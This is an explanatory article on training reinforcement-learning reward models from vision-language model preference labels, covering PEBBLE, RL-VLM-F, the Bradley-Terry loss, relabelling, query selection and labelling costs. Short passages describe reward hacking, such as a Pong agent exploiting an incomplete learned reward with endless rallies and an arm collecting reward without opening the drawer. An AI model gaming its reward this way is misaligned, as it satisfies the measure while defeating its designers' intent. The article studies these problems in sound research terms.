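# Learning reward models from vision-language model feedback in reinforcement learning

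## What a reward model is and why a vision-language model might teach it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. A video game can supply this number because it keeps score, but a robot arm in a kitchen has no score, so its reward must come from somewhere else. One source is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. The VLM evaluates pictures of the agent's behaviour, a much smaller network called the reward model learns from those evaluations, and the agent learns from the reward model.

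### Policy, reward, return and discount

In reinforcement learning, an agent might control a robot arm that has to open a drawer. At each discrete time step $t$, the agent receives the state $s_t$ (where the gripper and drawer handle are) and picks an action $a_t$, such as moving the gripper a centimetre to the left. It picks actions using a policy, usually a neural network that turns a state into probabilities over actions. The environment then moves to the next state and returns a reward $r_t$.

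A good policy looks further ahead than the next reward. It maximises the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ of its full value. Opening the drawer is therefore still worthwhile after a hundred steps without reward, but opening it sooner is worth more.

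Drawer opening is also a standard test. It is one of 50 simulated tasks in *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019), in which the same Sawyer robot arm works at a table with objects such as doors, buttons, windows and pegs. Most methods that use a VLM as teacher have been tested on these tasks. The amount of reward is a poor guide to whether the robot completed the task, so each task has its own success criterion, usually based on distance. For example, the drawer counts as open when its handle is within 3 cm of the target position. The success rate is the share of test episodes that meet the criterion.

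### Why hand-written rewards fail

The simplest reward for the drawer is 1 when it is open and 0 otherwise. That takes a minute to write and is nearly useless early in training, since an arm that moves at random almost never opens a drawer and the agent gets nothing to learn from. The usual remedy is a dense reward, which pays for partial progress. Meta-World's dense reward for this task is, in simplified notation,

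$$r = 5\,\big[\,L(\text{handle to target}) + L(\text{gripper to handle})\,\big]$$

where $L$ equals 1 when the distance is within a tolerance of a centimetre or two and falls smoothly towards 0 as the distance grows. The maximum is 10 per step. Notice that an arm which rests its gripper on the handle and never pulls collects at least 5 of those 10 points, step after step.

The formula also needs the exact coordinates of the handle, the gripper and the target. A simulator has these, but a real robot needs extra sensors. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) notes that earlier projects used accelerometers to detect a door opening, thermal cameras to detect pouring, and motion capture to follow objects.

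Reward functions are hard to write even when the programmer has every coordinate. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Meta-World+* how the benchmark's first rewards were written. The developers, who were specialists working in a simulator they had built themselves, wrote one function for a pick-and-place task and adapted it to the others, mostly by deleting steps. On some tasks, no amount of optimisation against the resulting reward produced a high success rate. The developers then wrote a new set of 50 functions and checked them against a standard learning algorithm, which reached roughly 90% success on at least 45 tasks after 20 million steps. When McLean and colleagues ran one multi-task algorithm, PaCo, on a set of ten tasks, it reached 26% success with the old rewards and 74% with the new ones.

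A reward that looks fine can also fail, because agents often find ways to earn a high return that the designer neither expected nor wanted. This problem is called reward exploitation or reward hacking. For some tasks, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, it is unclear what function of the robot's sensors would capture the goal (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*).

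### Learning the reward from comparisons

A person who cannot write a reward function for scrambling an egg can still recognise a well-scrambled one. Christiano and colleagues used this ability to train a reward model. They cut the agent's behaviour into segments, which are short runs of consecutive observations and actions, and showed a person two segments side by side as clips of one to two seconds. The person's answer gives a preference label $y$ for the segments $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, which is $(1,0)$ if the first is better, $(0,1)$ if the second is better and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for a tie. If the person cannot compare the clips, they may abstain, and the pair gets no training label.

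Christiano and colleagues found two reasons to ask for comparisons rather than scores. People give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Also, on the simulated robots, a reward model that learned from comparisons did much better than one that learned from the exact true reward totals, probably because those totals vary so widely in scale.

The reward model $\hat r$ is a network that takes a single state and action and outputs a number. The labels concern pairs of clips, so something has to connect the two. That is the job of the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

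$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^0_t, a^0_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}$$

In words: add up the predicted rewards over each clip, and the difference between the two sums fixes the probability that the teacher prefers one clip to the other. Chess players know the same idea from Elo ratings, where the gap in points gives the chance of winning. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all labels collected so far:

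$$\mathcal{L} = -\big(\,y(0)\log P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] + y(1)\log P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0]\,\big)$$

Suppose that in clip A the arm pulls the drawer halfway open, and in clip B it hovers above the handle. The current reward model gives A a total of 3.0 and B a total of 2.0. The gap is 1.0, so the predicted probability that the teacher prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.73$. If the teacher chooses A, the loss is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$. If the teacher chooses B, the loss is $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$, and the correction to the gap is about 2.7 times as large. If the teacher declares a tie, the loss is 0.81 and the update moves the two totals closer together.

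The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards. If the clips are equally long, adding 5 to the reward of every step changes no prediction, so a learned reward has no natural zero. Christiano and colleagues rescale theirs to a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation. Each label also applies to whole clips rather than single steps, so the network has to work out from many comparisons which steps mattered.

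A wrong label can produce a large loss. If the reward model correctly scores A 5 points higher than B, but the teacher mistakenly picks B, the loss for that pair is about 5. Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming that a person answers at random one time in ten, which limits the loss from any single label to about 3.

### What the labels cost

Christiano and colleagues trained agents with 700 labels from people and nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the simulated robotics tasks they tried. For Atari games they used 5,500 labels. Contractors needed three to five seconds per label, so the experiments took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 labels in under an hour. People judged less than 1% of the agent's experience, which was little by earlier standards. Christiano and colleagues estimated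 that 5,000 Atari labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

But that covers only one run of one task, and reinforcement learning results vary so much between runs that researchers repeat experiments several times. Christiano and colleagues averaged three to five runs when a program supplied the labels, but reported a single run when people did.

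The labelling also cannot all happen in advance. When the reward model learned only from clips gathered early in training, it captured only part of the true reward, and the agent exploited what it had missed. In the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless identical rallies. A person therefore has to be available while the agent trains. PEBBLE reduces the number of labels needed by letting the agent reuse past steps stored in its replay buffer. It recomputes the rewards for those steps after each update of the reward model (relabelling), but still needs a person to provide labels during training.

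### Two ways to use a pretrained model

One candidate to replace the person is an embedding model such as CLIP. CLIP consists of two encoders, one for images and one for text, which learned from captioned images to map a picture and a fitting caption to vectors that point in similar directions. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the similarity itself as the reward and named the approach VLM-RM, although CLIP only scores a match and writes no answer. With $l$ for the sentence that describes the task and $\psi(s)$ for the picture of state $s$, the reward is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

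$$R(s) = \frac{\mathrm{CLIP}_L(l)\cdot \mathrm{CLIP}_I(\psi(s))}{\lVert \mathrm{CLIP}_L(l)\rVert \, \lVert \mathrm{CLIP}_I(\psi(s))\rVert}$$

Rocamonde and colleagues used no labels and trained no reward model. To teach a simulated humanoid to kneel, they typed "a humanoid robot kneeling" and let it learn from the vision-language model's score. The humanoid learned five of eight poses with a 100% success rate: kneeling, standing up, raising its arms, doing the splits and sitting in the lotus position. The success rate was 64% for putting its hands on its hips and 0% for crossing its arms and standing on one leg, though the last may be impossible for a simulated body with round feet. One of the researchers judged 100 episodes per task and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half the steps.

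Of four CLIP models tried on the kneeling task, the largest gave a 100% success rate and the other three gave 0%, even though agreement between the reward and human labels improved smoothly with model size. This comparison covers one task with two runs per model, so it is only tentative evidence of a sharp threshold. The simulator's appearance also affected success. With the original colours and camera, the robot knelt in 36% of episodes. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and adding a better camera angle raised it to 100%.

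These experiments used the models available in 2023, but the weakness they exposed has persisted. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) still describes similarity rewards as often noisy and inconsistent, and as heavily dependent on the wording of the task and on how closely the images resemble the pretraining data. This happens because a cosine similarity reduces the whole image to one number, which is affected by the table, the lighting and the arm as well as the drawer. Rocamonde and colleagues tried to remove the irrelevant part by adding a second, neutral description ("a humanoid robot") and keeping mainly the direction from that description to the goal. This brought the reward closer to human labels, mostly for the smaller models, but the poses that had failed before still failed.

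A generative VLM can instead provide feedback by answering questions. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) gives a model such as GPT-4 Vision or Gemini a description of the task and two images from the agent's training, and asks which image better achieves the goal. The answer serves as a preference label, and a separate reward model learns from it through the Bradley-Terry loss, just as it would from a person's answer. The VLM can also give other kinds of feedback. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) collects a rating for one segment at a time, and one could even request a raw score.

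### Counting the calls

The direct route needs a score for every image the agent learns from. Rocamonde and colleagues' humanoid runs lasted 10 million steps, which required 10 million passes through the image encoder, and they spread the rendering and encoding over four graphics processors. This is feasible with CLIP because it is small, but not with a large generative model. Venuto, Islam and colleagues (2024) note in *Code as Reward* that querying a VLM frequently would slow training significantly, so they have the VLM write a reward program once.

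Training a separate reward model is another way to avoid calling the VLM at every step. The small network computes each reward with very little compute, and the VLM is called only when new labels are needed. Christiano and colleagues estimated that this reduces the number of interactions with the teacher by roughly a factor of 1,000. Their teachers were people, but the same reasoning applies to a slow, expensive model. If one call takes a second, ten million calls in a row would take 116 days, while 2,000 would take 33 minutes. Running calls in parallel shortens both times but doesn't change their ratio. The total spent on VLM calls depends on how many labels the reward model needs, and a longer training run does not by itself require more of them.

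A reward model reduces the number of labels needed, but it must generalize from a few thousand labels to millions of states. It will get some of them wrong, and training will push the agent toward states where the predicted reward is too high.

### The scripted teacher

To study how accurate the labels have to be, researchers use a scripted teacher, a program that adds up the simulator's true reward over each segment and labels the one with the larger total as preferred. Its labels are instant and free, so researchers can run far more experiments than they could with people. Because it needs a true reward, it is useful as a reference point for testing but can't help with the egg.

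A scripted teacher that never errs makes the method under test look better than it is, so *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defines several flawed teachers. The "mistake" teacher flips 10% of its labels. The "stochastic" teacher draws its answers from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it often prefers the worse segment when the two are close. The "skip" teacher gives no answer when both segments earn too little reward, and the "equal" teacher declares a tie when their total rewards are close. *RIME* (2024) defines "close" as a difference of less than a tenth of what the current policy earns on average over a segment of that length.

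On two walking and two robot-arm tasks, both PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method learned fairly well from labels that were always right, but often did badly with the mistake and stochastic teachers. On the four-legged walking task, teachers that could declare a tie or abstain worked better than one that always had to choose, even though its choices were correct. For a VLM, this suggests that even one wrong label in ten can do damage, and that allowing it to answer "no difference" may work better than making it always pick a side. The mistake teacher is an imperfect stand-in for a VLM, however, because it errs at random. A VLM may misread the same kind of picture every time, and a reward model can learn a consistent error as readily as the task.

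## The training loop inherited from human feedback: PEBBLE

Lee, Smith and Abbeel designed PEBBLE in 2021 for human teachers. Most later systems keep its training loop and put a VLM in the person's place. *RL-VLM-F* builds directly on PEBBLE's implementation, and Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, run much the same loop with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026, as the teacher. The loop goes like this:

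1. The agent explores for several thousand steps without a teacher and earns reward for reaching unfamiliar states.
2. At a fixed interval the program holds a feedback session. It picks pairs of segments from the agent's past behaviour and asks the teacher which segment in each pair is better.
3. The reward model trains on every label collected so far, using the Bradley-Terry loss.
4. The updated reward model recomputes the reward of every step in the replay buffer.
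5. The agent goes back to acting and learning, now with the new rewards, until the next session.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the query budget runs out. After that the reward model stays fixed and the agent keeps learning from it.

### Learning from old experience

Christiano and colleagues trained their agents with on-policy algorithms, which update the policy only from steps that the current policy has just taken and then discard those steps. This works well with a reward model that keeps changing, because no old data is reused, but it requires a lot of new experience.

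PEBBLE uses an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from steps that earlier versions of the policy took. A replay buffer stores each step as a transition, which consists of a state $s$, an action $a$, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. The agent learns from random batches of these transitions, so a step in which the arm happened to touch the drawer handle can contribute to hundreds of updates.

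The particular algorithm is soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains two kinds of network. The actor is the policy. The critic, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the return the agent will get if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. Waiting for the real return would take a whole episode, so the critic learns from a target that combines one reward with an estimate of everything after it:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\big(\bar Q(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a'\mid s')\big)$$

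Here $a'$ is an action that the current policy $\pi$ picks in the next state, and $\bar Q$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, which keeps the target from changing sharply at every update. The term with $\alpha$ adds a small bonus for unpredictable choices, so that the agent keeps trying alternatives (the "soft" part). Training the critic reduces the squared difference between $Q(s,a)$ and the target. The actor then shifts towards actions with a high $Q$, with the same small bonus for unpredictability.

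Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with PrefPPO, their on-policy update of the 2017 method, and gave both the same exploration phase and way of choosing queries. Over ten runs per task, PEBBLE outperformed PrefPPO in most environments, and by a wide margin on the two robot-arm tasks.

### Exploration before the first label

At the start the policy is random, so a robot arm mostly twitches near its starting position, and a teacher comparing two clips has little basis for preferring either. PEBBLE therefore begins by rewarding the agent for visiting varied states. It aims for high state entropy, $\mathcal H(s) = -\mathbb E[\log p(s)]$, which is large when the agent's visits are spread over many states.

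Computing this directly would require $p(s)$, the probability of visiting each state, and nobody has that for a robot with dozens of coordinates. PEBBLE measures crowding instead. The agent's reward during this phase, called the intrinsic reward because it comes from no teacher, is

$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^k \rVert$$

where $s^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $s$ among states the agent has already visited. If that neighbour is 0.01 away, the reward is $-4.6$. If it is 0.5 away, the reward is $-0.7$. The agent moves towards thinly visited regions, and the reward there falls as they fill up. Lee and colleagues ran this phase for 10,000 steps with PEBBLE. Katkuri and colleagues run it for 9,000, during which they make no VLM calls.

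Lee, Smith and Abbeel tested the parts of PEBBLE on Quadruped-walk, a task in which a simulated four-legged robot has to walk. They started with the plain off-policy learner, then added relabelling and finally the exploration phase. Relabelling improved performance substantially, and exploration made learning faster and the final result better.

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on a simulated running robot with two scripted teachers, one that preferred speed and one that preferred saving energy. Without the exploration phase, the agent improved sooner, presumably because it used no steps to seek out novel states, but its final returns were lower on average over five runs. LEMUR draws its query pairs only from the exploration phase, while PEBBLE also draws them from later behaviour, so this result may overstate how much exploration matters to PEBBLE.

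The phase of exploring without feedback can be a problem on a real robot. Katkuri and colleagues, who would like to use their method on physical hardware, concede that an arm may do undesirable things during it. The phase is optional, and *Residual Reward Models* (2025) skips it, starting instead from a reward built on prior knowledge.

The switch from exploration to the first reward model also causes a problem, because the critic has learned to value novelty and the new reward measures something else. *RIME* reports a marked drop in performance at this point when the labels contain errors. The critic learns from a poor reward model and its errors carry over to the policy, which loses much of what it gained from exploring. RIME therefore trains the reward model during exploration to predict the intrinsic reward, rescaled to lie between $-1$ and $1$. The reward then changes less abruptly,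 and in RIME's test the drop was smaller and the recovery faster. Katkuri and colleagues instead keep the policy and the stored steps but reset the critic, which removes its estimates of novelty.

### How often to ask

A feedback session has a size and an interval, and together with the query budget these determine how many times the reward model changes. The settings vary a lot between experiments:

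| Experiment | Queries per session | Steps between sessions | Query budget | Sessions the budget allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, Quadruped-walk | 200 | 30,000 | 2,000 | 10 |
| Lee and colleagues, Meta-World | 100 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 200 |
| *Residual Reward Models*, Meta-World's Sweep Into | 50 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 200 |
| *RL-VLM-F*, Meta-World | 40 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 500 |
| Katkuri and colleagues, Meta-World | 4 | 500 | 728 | 182 |

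Small, frequent sessions would be tiresome for a person, who would have to stay at the computer to answer four questions at a time, but they are not a problem for a VLM.

Feedback sessions can vary in size over training. Larger early sessions might help because the reward model is still untrained, while larger late sessions might help because the behaviour is more interesting by then. Lee and colleagues tested both ideas with a scripted teacher that never erred. One schedule shrank the sessions in proportion to $T/(t+T)$, where $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the episode length, and the other enlarged them in proportion to $(T+t)/T$. With the same total number of labels, neither schedule brought a large gain over equal sessions in most environments.

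### Refitting the reward model

PEBBLE's reward model is an ensemble of three networks. They start from different random weights and train on the same labels, and the agent receives the average of their outputs as its reward. In the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, each is a small network with three layers of 256 units that takes the robot's coordinates as input. When a VLM provides the labels, the reward model usually takes images instead. *RL-VLM-F* uses a four-layer convolutional network for the Meta-World tasks and the larger ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, for the cloth, rope and water tasks.

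Each session adds its labels to the earlier ones, and the networks train on all of them. Old labels stay useful because the teacher's judgement of two clips doesn't depend on the current policy or reward model. For example, a teacher that prefers a half-open drawer to a closed one at step 10,000 will still prefer it at step 500,000.

Researchers must judge how long to train the networks at each session. Too few updates leave the networks almost unchanged by the new labels, while with too many, a network can memorise the first hundred labels and learn little that applies to other states. Katkuri and colleagues set aside a fifth of the labels for validation and make at most 25 passes over the rest, stopping early after five passes without improvement.

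Each session usually trains the reward networks from a warm start, continuing from the weights of the last session. The alternative is a fresh start, which resets the networks and trains them again on the full set of labels. A warm start takes less compute, and the reward tends to change less between sessions, which makes the critic easier to train. However, the networks can have trouble moving away from what they learned first.

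*Residual Reward Models* reports an extreme case, in which the reward model first learned from demonstrations by minimising a squared error and switched to preference labels after 400,000 steps. Its gradients, which determine how far each update moves the weights, fell to nearly zero as soon as the loss changed, and the model stopped learning. The agent's performance levelled off far below that of the paper's proposed method, which keeps the first reward fixed and trains a second network to predict a correction to it. Pretraining on a different target doesn't always have this effect, since RIME's reward model also begins by predicting something other than preferences and goes on learning.

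The last layer of each network applies the tanh function, which keeps the output between $-1$ and $1$. Without a limit like this, the network could keep lowering the Bradley-Terry loss by widening the gap between segments it already ranks correctly. The scale of the rewards could then drift upwards from session to session, and the critic's value estimates would have to keep adjusting. With the limit and a discount of 0.99, the discounted sum of rewards can't exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ in magnitude.

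When a segment is a single image, as in *RL-VLM-F*, the limit means that two rewards can differ by at most 2, so the reward model can never give a preference a probability above $1/(1+e^{-2}) = 0.88$. A wrong label therefore produces a loss of at most 2.13, which limits its influence on the network. The loss on a correct label is at least 0.13, so it never reaches zero, even when the network ranks the pair correctly. With segments of 25 steps, the summed rewards can differ by up to 50, and the limit hardly matters.

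Lee and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect of wrong labels by replacing each label of 1 or 0 with 0.95 or 0.05. They tested this by training PEBBLE with a scripted teacher that got one label in ten wrong. On a two-legged walking task with 500 labels, the gain was marginal.

### Why stored rewards go out of date

Off-policy learning assumes that a stored transition remains valid. The states and action do, because they record what happened, but the reward is the output of the reward model in use at the time, so it can become outdated when that model is updated.

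Suppose that early in training the arm pulled the drawer a few centimetres, and the reward model gave that step 0.2. After more labels, the reward model gives the same step 0.7. The critic values the next state at 10 (including the small bonus for variety), and the discount is 0.99. The old transition has the target $0.2 + 0.99 \times 10 = 10.1$. If the arm makes the same movement now, the new transition has the target $0.7 + 0.99 \times 10 = 10.6$. The critic is therefore trained on two different targets for the same state and action. If they appear equally often, its estimate settles near 10.35, which matches neither target.

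Small reward errors accumulate because the critic builds each estimate on the next one. With a discount factor of 0.99, if every reward along the way is too low by 0.5, the errors add up to $0.5/(1-0.99) = 50$. They also affect actions unequally, since the estimate for an action the agent tried often in the past relies on many old rewards, while the estimate for a newly discovered action uses only current ones. The actor compares these estimates and may choose the wrong action. Relabelling the old rewards with the current reward model removes this inconsistency.

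The benefit of relabelling varies between experiments. In *LEMUR*'s tests, removing only relabelling caused a modest drop in performance, while Lee, Smith and Abbeel saw a large improvement from adding it. In a more extreme case, from *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent starts with recordings of poor behaviour, and each recorded step is provisionally given a reward of zero. When these rewards stayed at zero throughout training on a two-legged walking task, the agent performed worse, probably because some of the steps deserved more than zero and were never corrected. Relabelling probably helps more when the first rewards are further from correct and more of them remain in the buffer.

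### What relabelling costs

*Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review of the field, names the high cost of relabelling as the main limitation of this approach. The cost is easy to work out. Take a run of a million steps with a session every 4,000 steps and a buffer that keeps everything. There are 250 sessions. The first rescores 4,000 transitions, the second 8,000, and the last a million:

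$$4{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 250) \approx 125 \text{ million}$$

Three networks score each transition, for a total of about 375 million evaluations. Scoring each step only once, when it arrives, would take 3 million. For a run of $T$ steps with a session every $K$ steps, the number of rescored transitions is roughly $T^2/2K$, so doubling the length of the run quadruples the rescoring. The Quadruped-walk schedule in the table above has ten sessions 30,000 steps apart and rescores fewer than 2 million transitions.

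Even 375 million evaluations are manageable for a small network that reads coordinates, because a graphics processor handles thousands at once. Images are harder to handle because the program has to store every one. An uncompressed colour image of 300 by 300 pixels takes up 270,000 bytes, so a million would fill 270 gigabytes. Katkuri and colleagues store theirs as compressed JPEG files, which take up less space but have to be decoded.

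They also cap the buffer at 100,000 images to limit memory use and reward processing. Their runs last only 100,000 steps, so the cap never discards anything. In the million-step example, it would reduce the 125 million rescored transitions to about 24 million, but the agent would lose everything older than 100,000 steps, including all the varied behaviour from the exploration phase.

Holding sessions half as often halves the computation spent on relabeling, but the agent then works for longer with an outdated reward. Another option is to rescore a transition only when the agent draws it from the buffer. *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (2020) relabels at that moment, but does so to reassign old experience among several tasks. In the example, rescoring at every draw would take more computation than rescoring the whole buffer after each session. SAC in these experiments typically draws a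 batch of 512 transitions for every new step, so it makes about 2 million draws between sessions, while a full pass over the buffer never covers more than 1 million transitions. Rescoring at every draw would take less computation if sessions came every 500 steps and the buffer were large. Methods that learn from a fixed set of recordings need only a single pass, after the reward model has finished training.

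Even with correct rewards, an agent can still learn from the wrong experience. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that the critic gets too little training on the states the current policy visits. When the buffer holds a million transitions, the latest 4,000 make up 0.4% of it, or about two in a batch of 512. The paper's method instead draws half of each batch from recent steps and half from the whole buffer. It also chooses queries from recent behaviour, so the reward model is most accurate on the states the current policy visits.

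### Choosing which pairs to show

A buffer with thousands of segments contains millions of possible pairs, and the feedback budget covers a tiny share of them. The simplest way to choose pairs is uniform sampling, which picks them at random. PEBBLE also has two methods that draw a larger random batch of pairs and keep the ones for which the reward model's predictions are most uncertain.

Disagreement sampling keeps the pairs for which the predicted probability that the second segment is better varies most across the networks in the ensemble. Entropy sampling uses a single prediction $p$ and keeps the pairs with the highest entropy, $-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$, which peaks when $p$ is 0.5.

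Disagreement sampling and entropy sampling can pick quite different pairs. Suppose the three networks give probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for one pair. They disagree strongly, so a label will correct at least one of them. For a second pair, all three give 0.5. Disagreement sampling ranks that pair at the bottom, while entropy sampling ranks it at the top. The networks may all output 0.5 because they haven't learned which segment is better, or because the segments are equally good, in which case a label provides little information.

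Lee, Smith and Abbeel found that disagreement and entropy sampling both beat uniform sampling on Quadruped-walk but did not help on simpler walking and running tasks. In the later benchmark, Lee and colleagues again found that both methods did better than uniform sampling on Quadruped-walk, over ten runs. They also tried coverage sampling, which picks pairs as unlike each other as possible, but it was no better than uniform sampling and took longer to run.

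*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) uses disagreement sampling throughout because it most reliably produced the best policies. *LEMUR* reports only a modest gain from entropy sampling and keeps to uniform sampling. In its experiments, segment length mattered more than how the pairs were chosen. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs its experiments on RIME's version of the loop and still offers uniform, disagreement, entropy and coverage sampling.

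It is doubtful whether the advantage of sampling uncertain pairs carries over to a VLM. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with 2,000 queries and a teacher that could declare a tie, disagreement and entropy sampling received more ties than the other methods but still led to higher returns. However, their scripted teacher recognised every tie correctly, and the reward model also learned from the ties. *RL-VLM-F* discards a pair when the VLM reports no difference, so the query uses a call without producing a label. Its VLMs were also less accurate on pairs that showed similar progress, which are the pairs a reasonably good reward model is least sure about. Both *RL-VLM-F* and Katkuri and colleagues' main experiments use uniform sampling, while the later method SPEAR accounts for abstentions when choosing queries.

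## Comparing two images: RL-VLM-F

Yufei Wang, Zhanyi Sun and five colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, posted *RL-VLM-F* in February 2024 and presented it at ICML that July. They kept PEBBLE's loop but used a VLM for the labelling, with Google's Gemini-Pro on six tasks and OpenAI's GPT-4 Vision (GPT-4V) on a seventh. Newer models have since replaced both, but later systems still borrow the prompt, the test tasks and the camera settings.

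For each new task, the user writes a goal in a few words, such as "to open the drawer". The rest of the prompt is the same for every task.

### Two calls for one label

Suppose the first image shows the drawer shut and the second shows it pulled halfway out. The program sends both to the VLM with three questions: what the first image shows, what the second shows, and whether they differ in how well they achieve the goal. The VLM answers in free text. In a second call, the program sends back the questions and that answer, without the images, and asks for a single number: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, and −1 if the answer is inconclusive or there is no difference.

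Because the second call contains only text, an ordinary language model could handle it, but Wang and colleagues used the same VLM for both calls for simplicity. If the first answer describes a shut drawer as slightly open, the VLM can't check that description against the image in the second call. Each label also requires two calls, so the 728 labels in one of Katkuri and colleagues' runs of this method took 1,456 calls.

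RL-VLM-F discards every pair that the vision-language model labels −1. The label covers both ties and abstentions, so the reward model can't learn from ties.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, started from this prompt and found that the VLM's choice depended on the order of the images, often favouring the later one, and that the VLM sometimes attributed features of one image to the other. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, measured the order effect in Ovis2, a small open model, using a similar prompt that the model answers in a single reply. They showed every pair in both orders, so an unbiased model would have chosen the second image about half the time. Ovis2 chose it at least 80% of the time on all four Meta-World tasks.

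RL-VLM-F draws its pairs in random order, so this bias adds random errors and doesn't favour any drawer position, but the errors can still do a lot of damage. If a VLM blindly picks the second image in 40% of pairs and judges the rest correctly, 20% of its labels are wrong. That is twice the error rate of the "mistake" teacher that already hurt PEBBLE's performance.

### What the reward model and the policy see

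As the agent acts, RL-VLM-F stores each image in an image buffer alongside the replay buffer. In each feedback session, it draws random pairs from the image buffer. The rest of the loop follows PEBBLE.

The reward model takes an image as input, but the policy takes numbers from the simulator. On the Meta-World tasks, it gets 39 numbers, including the positions of the gripper, the objects and the goal. On the cloth task, it gets the positions of 64 points on the fabric. RL-VLM-F therefore computes the reward without coordinates, but the policy still needs them. On a real robot, sensors would still have to locate the drawer handle at every step, or the policy would have to learn from camera images, which these experiments didn't test.

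Each segment is a single image, which suits tasks where a snapshot shows how far the agent has got, but a snapshot can't show which way something is moving. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a small example called RingWorld, in which an agent has to keep moving clockwise around a closed loop. Any score for single positions that rises along part of the loop must fall again before the lap is complete, so it can't reward clockwise movement everywhere. An agent rewarded by such a score failed, while one rewarded for the change between two images learned the task.

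Other methods show the VLM more of the behaviour. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* keeps the two calls but sends the first, middle and last frames of each segment, because one frame showed too little and thirty made the queries slow.

### The schedule

Wang and colleagues set the number of queries separately for each group of tasks. The last column follows from the other three:

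| Task | Queries per session | Steps between sessions | Query budget | Steps until the budget runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Drawer, Soccer, Sweep Into | 40 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 2,000,000 |
| CartPole | 50 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Straighten Rope, Pass Water | 100 | 5,000 | 12,000 | 600,000 |
| Fold Cloth | 50 | 1,000 | 500 | 10,000 |

On the Meta-World tasks, a run of a million steps allows 250 sessions, or 10,000 queries, which is half the cap of 20,000. Each query takes two calls, so the run makes about 20,000 calls.

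Fold Cloth, at the other extreme, has a budget of only 500 queries because of GPT-4V's usage quota. The queries run out after ten sessions, so the reward model then stays fixed and nothing the agent does after step 10,000 gets a label. This matters less in Fold Cloth because each action is a complete pick-and-place movement and the gripper already holds the corner of the cloth at the start.

Quotas later became a problem for Gemini too. According to the notes with the *RL-VLM-F* code, Google cut the free allowance for Gemini-Pro 1.0 to 1,500 requests a day, so 20,000 calls would take 13 days. The developers therefore released some of the labels from their own runs. A new agent can learn from these without calling a VLM, although the labelled images show the behaviour of earlier agents. Performance with the released labels was roughly the same on six tasks and worse on Sweep Into.

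That seems to conflict with Christiano and colleagues' finding that the agent could exploit a reward learned from labels gathered in advance. The results may differ because their clips came only from early in training, while the released labels were collected at intervals throughout training and so cover competent behaviour. If so, a second run of the same task may need few new labels.

### Seven tasks and five comparisons

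CartPole is a standard beginner's problem in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. The three Meta-World tasks are to open a drawer, push a football into a goal, and sweep a cube into a hole in the table. The other three tasks come from SoftGym, a simulator for soft objects and liquids. They are to fold a cloth diagonally, straighten a rope, and move a glass of water without spilling it. Wang and colleagues ran each task five times, measuring the success rate on the Meta-World tasks and the total true reward per episode on the others.

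They compared RL-VLM-F with four other ways to get a reward from a sentence and some images:

- VLM Score asks the same VLM to grade a single image from 0 to 1, and a reward model learns to predict the grade.
- CLIP Score is the cosine similarity that Rocamonde and colleagues used.
- BLIP-2 Score works the same way with a different embedding model.
- RoboCLIP compares a video of the whole episode with the sentence. It works best with a demonstration video, which it didn't get here, and it ran only on the Meta-World tasks.

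The fifth comparison was a scripted teacher based on each benchmark's own reward function. All methods used the same policy learner and settings.

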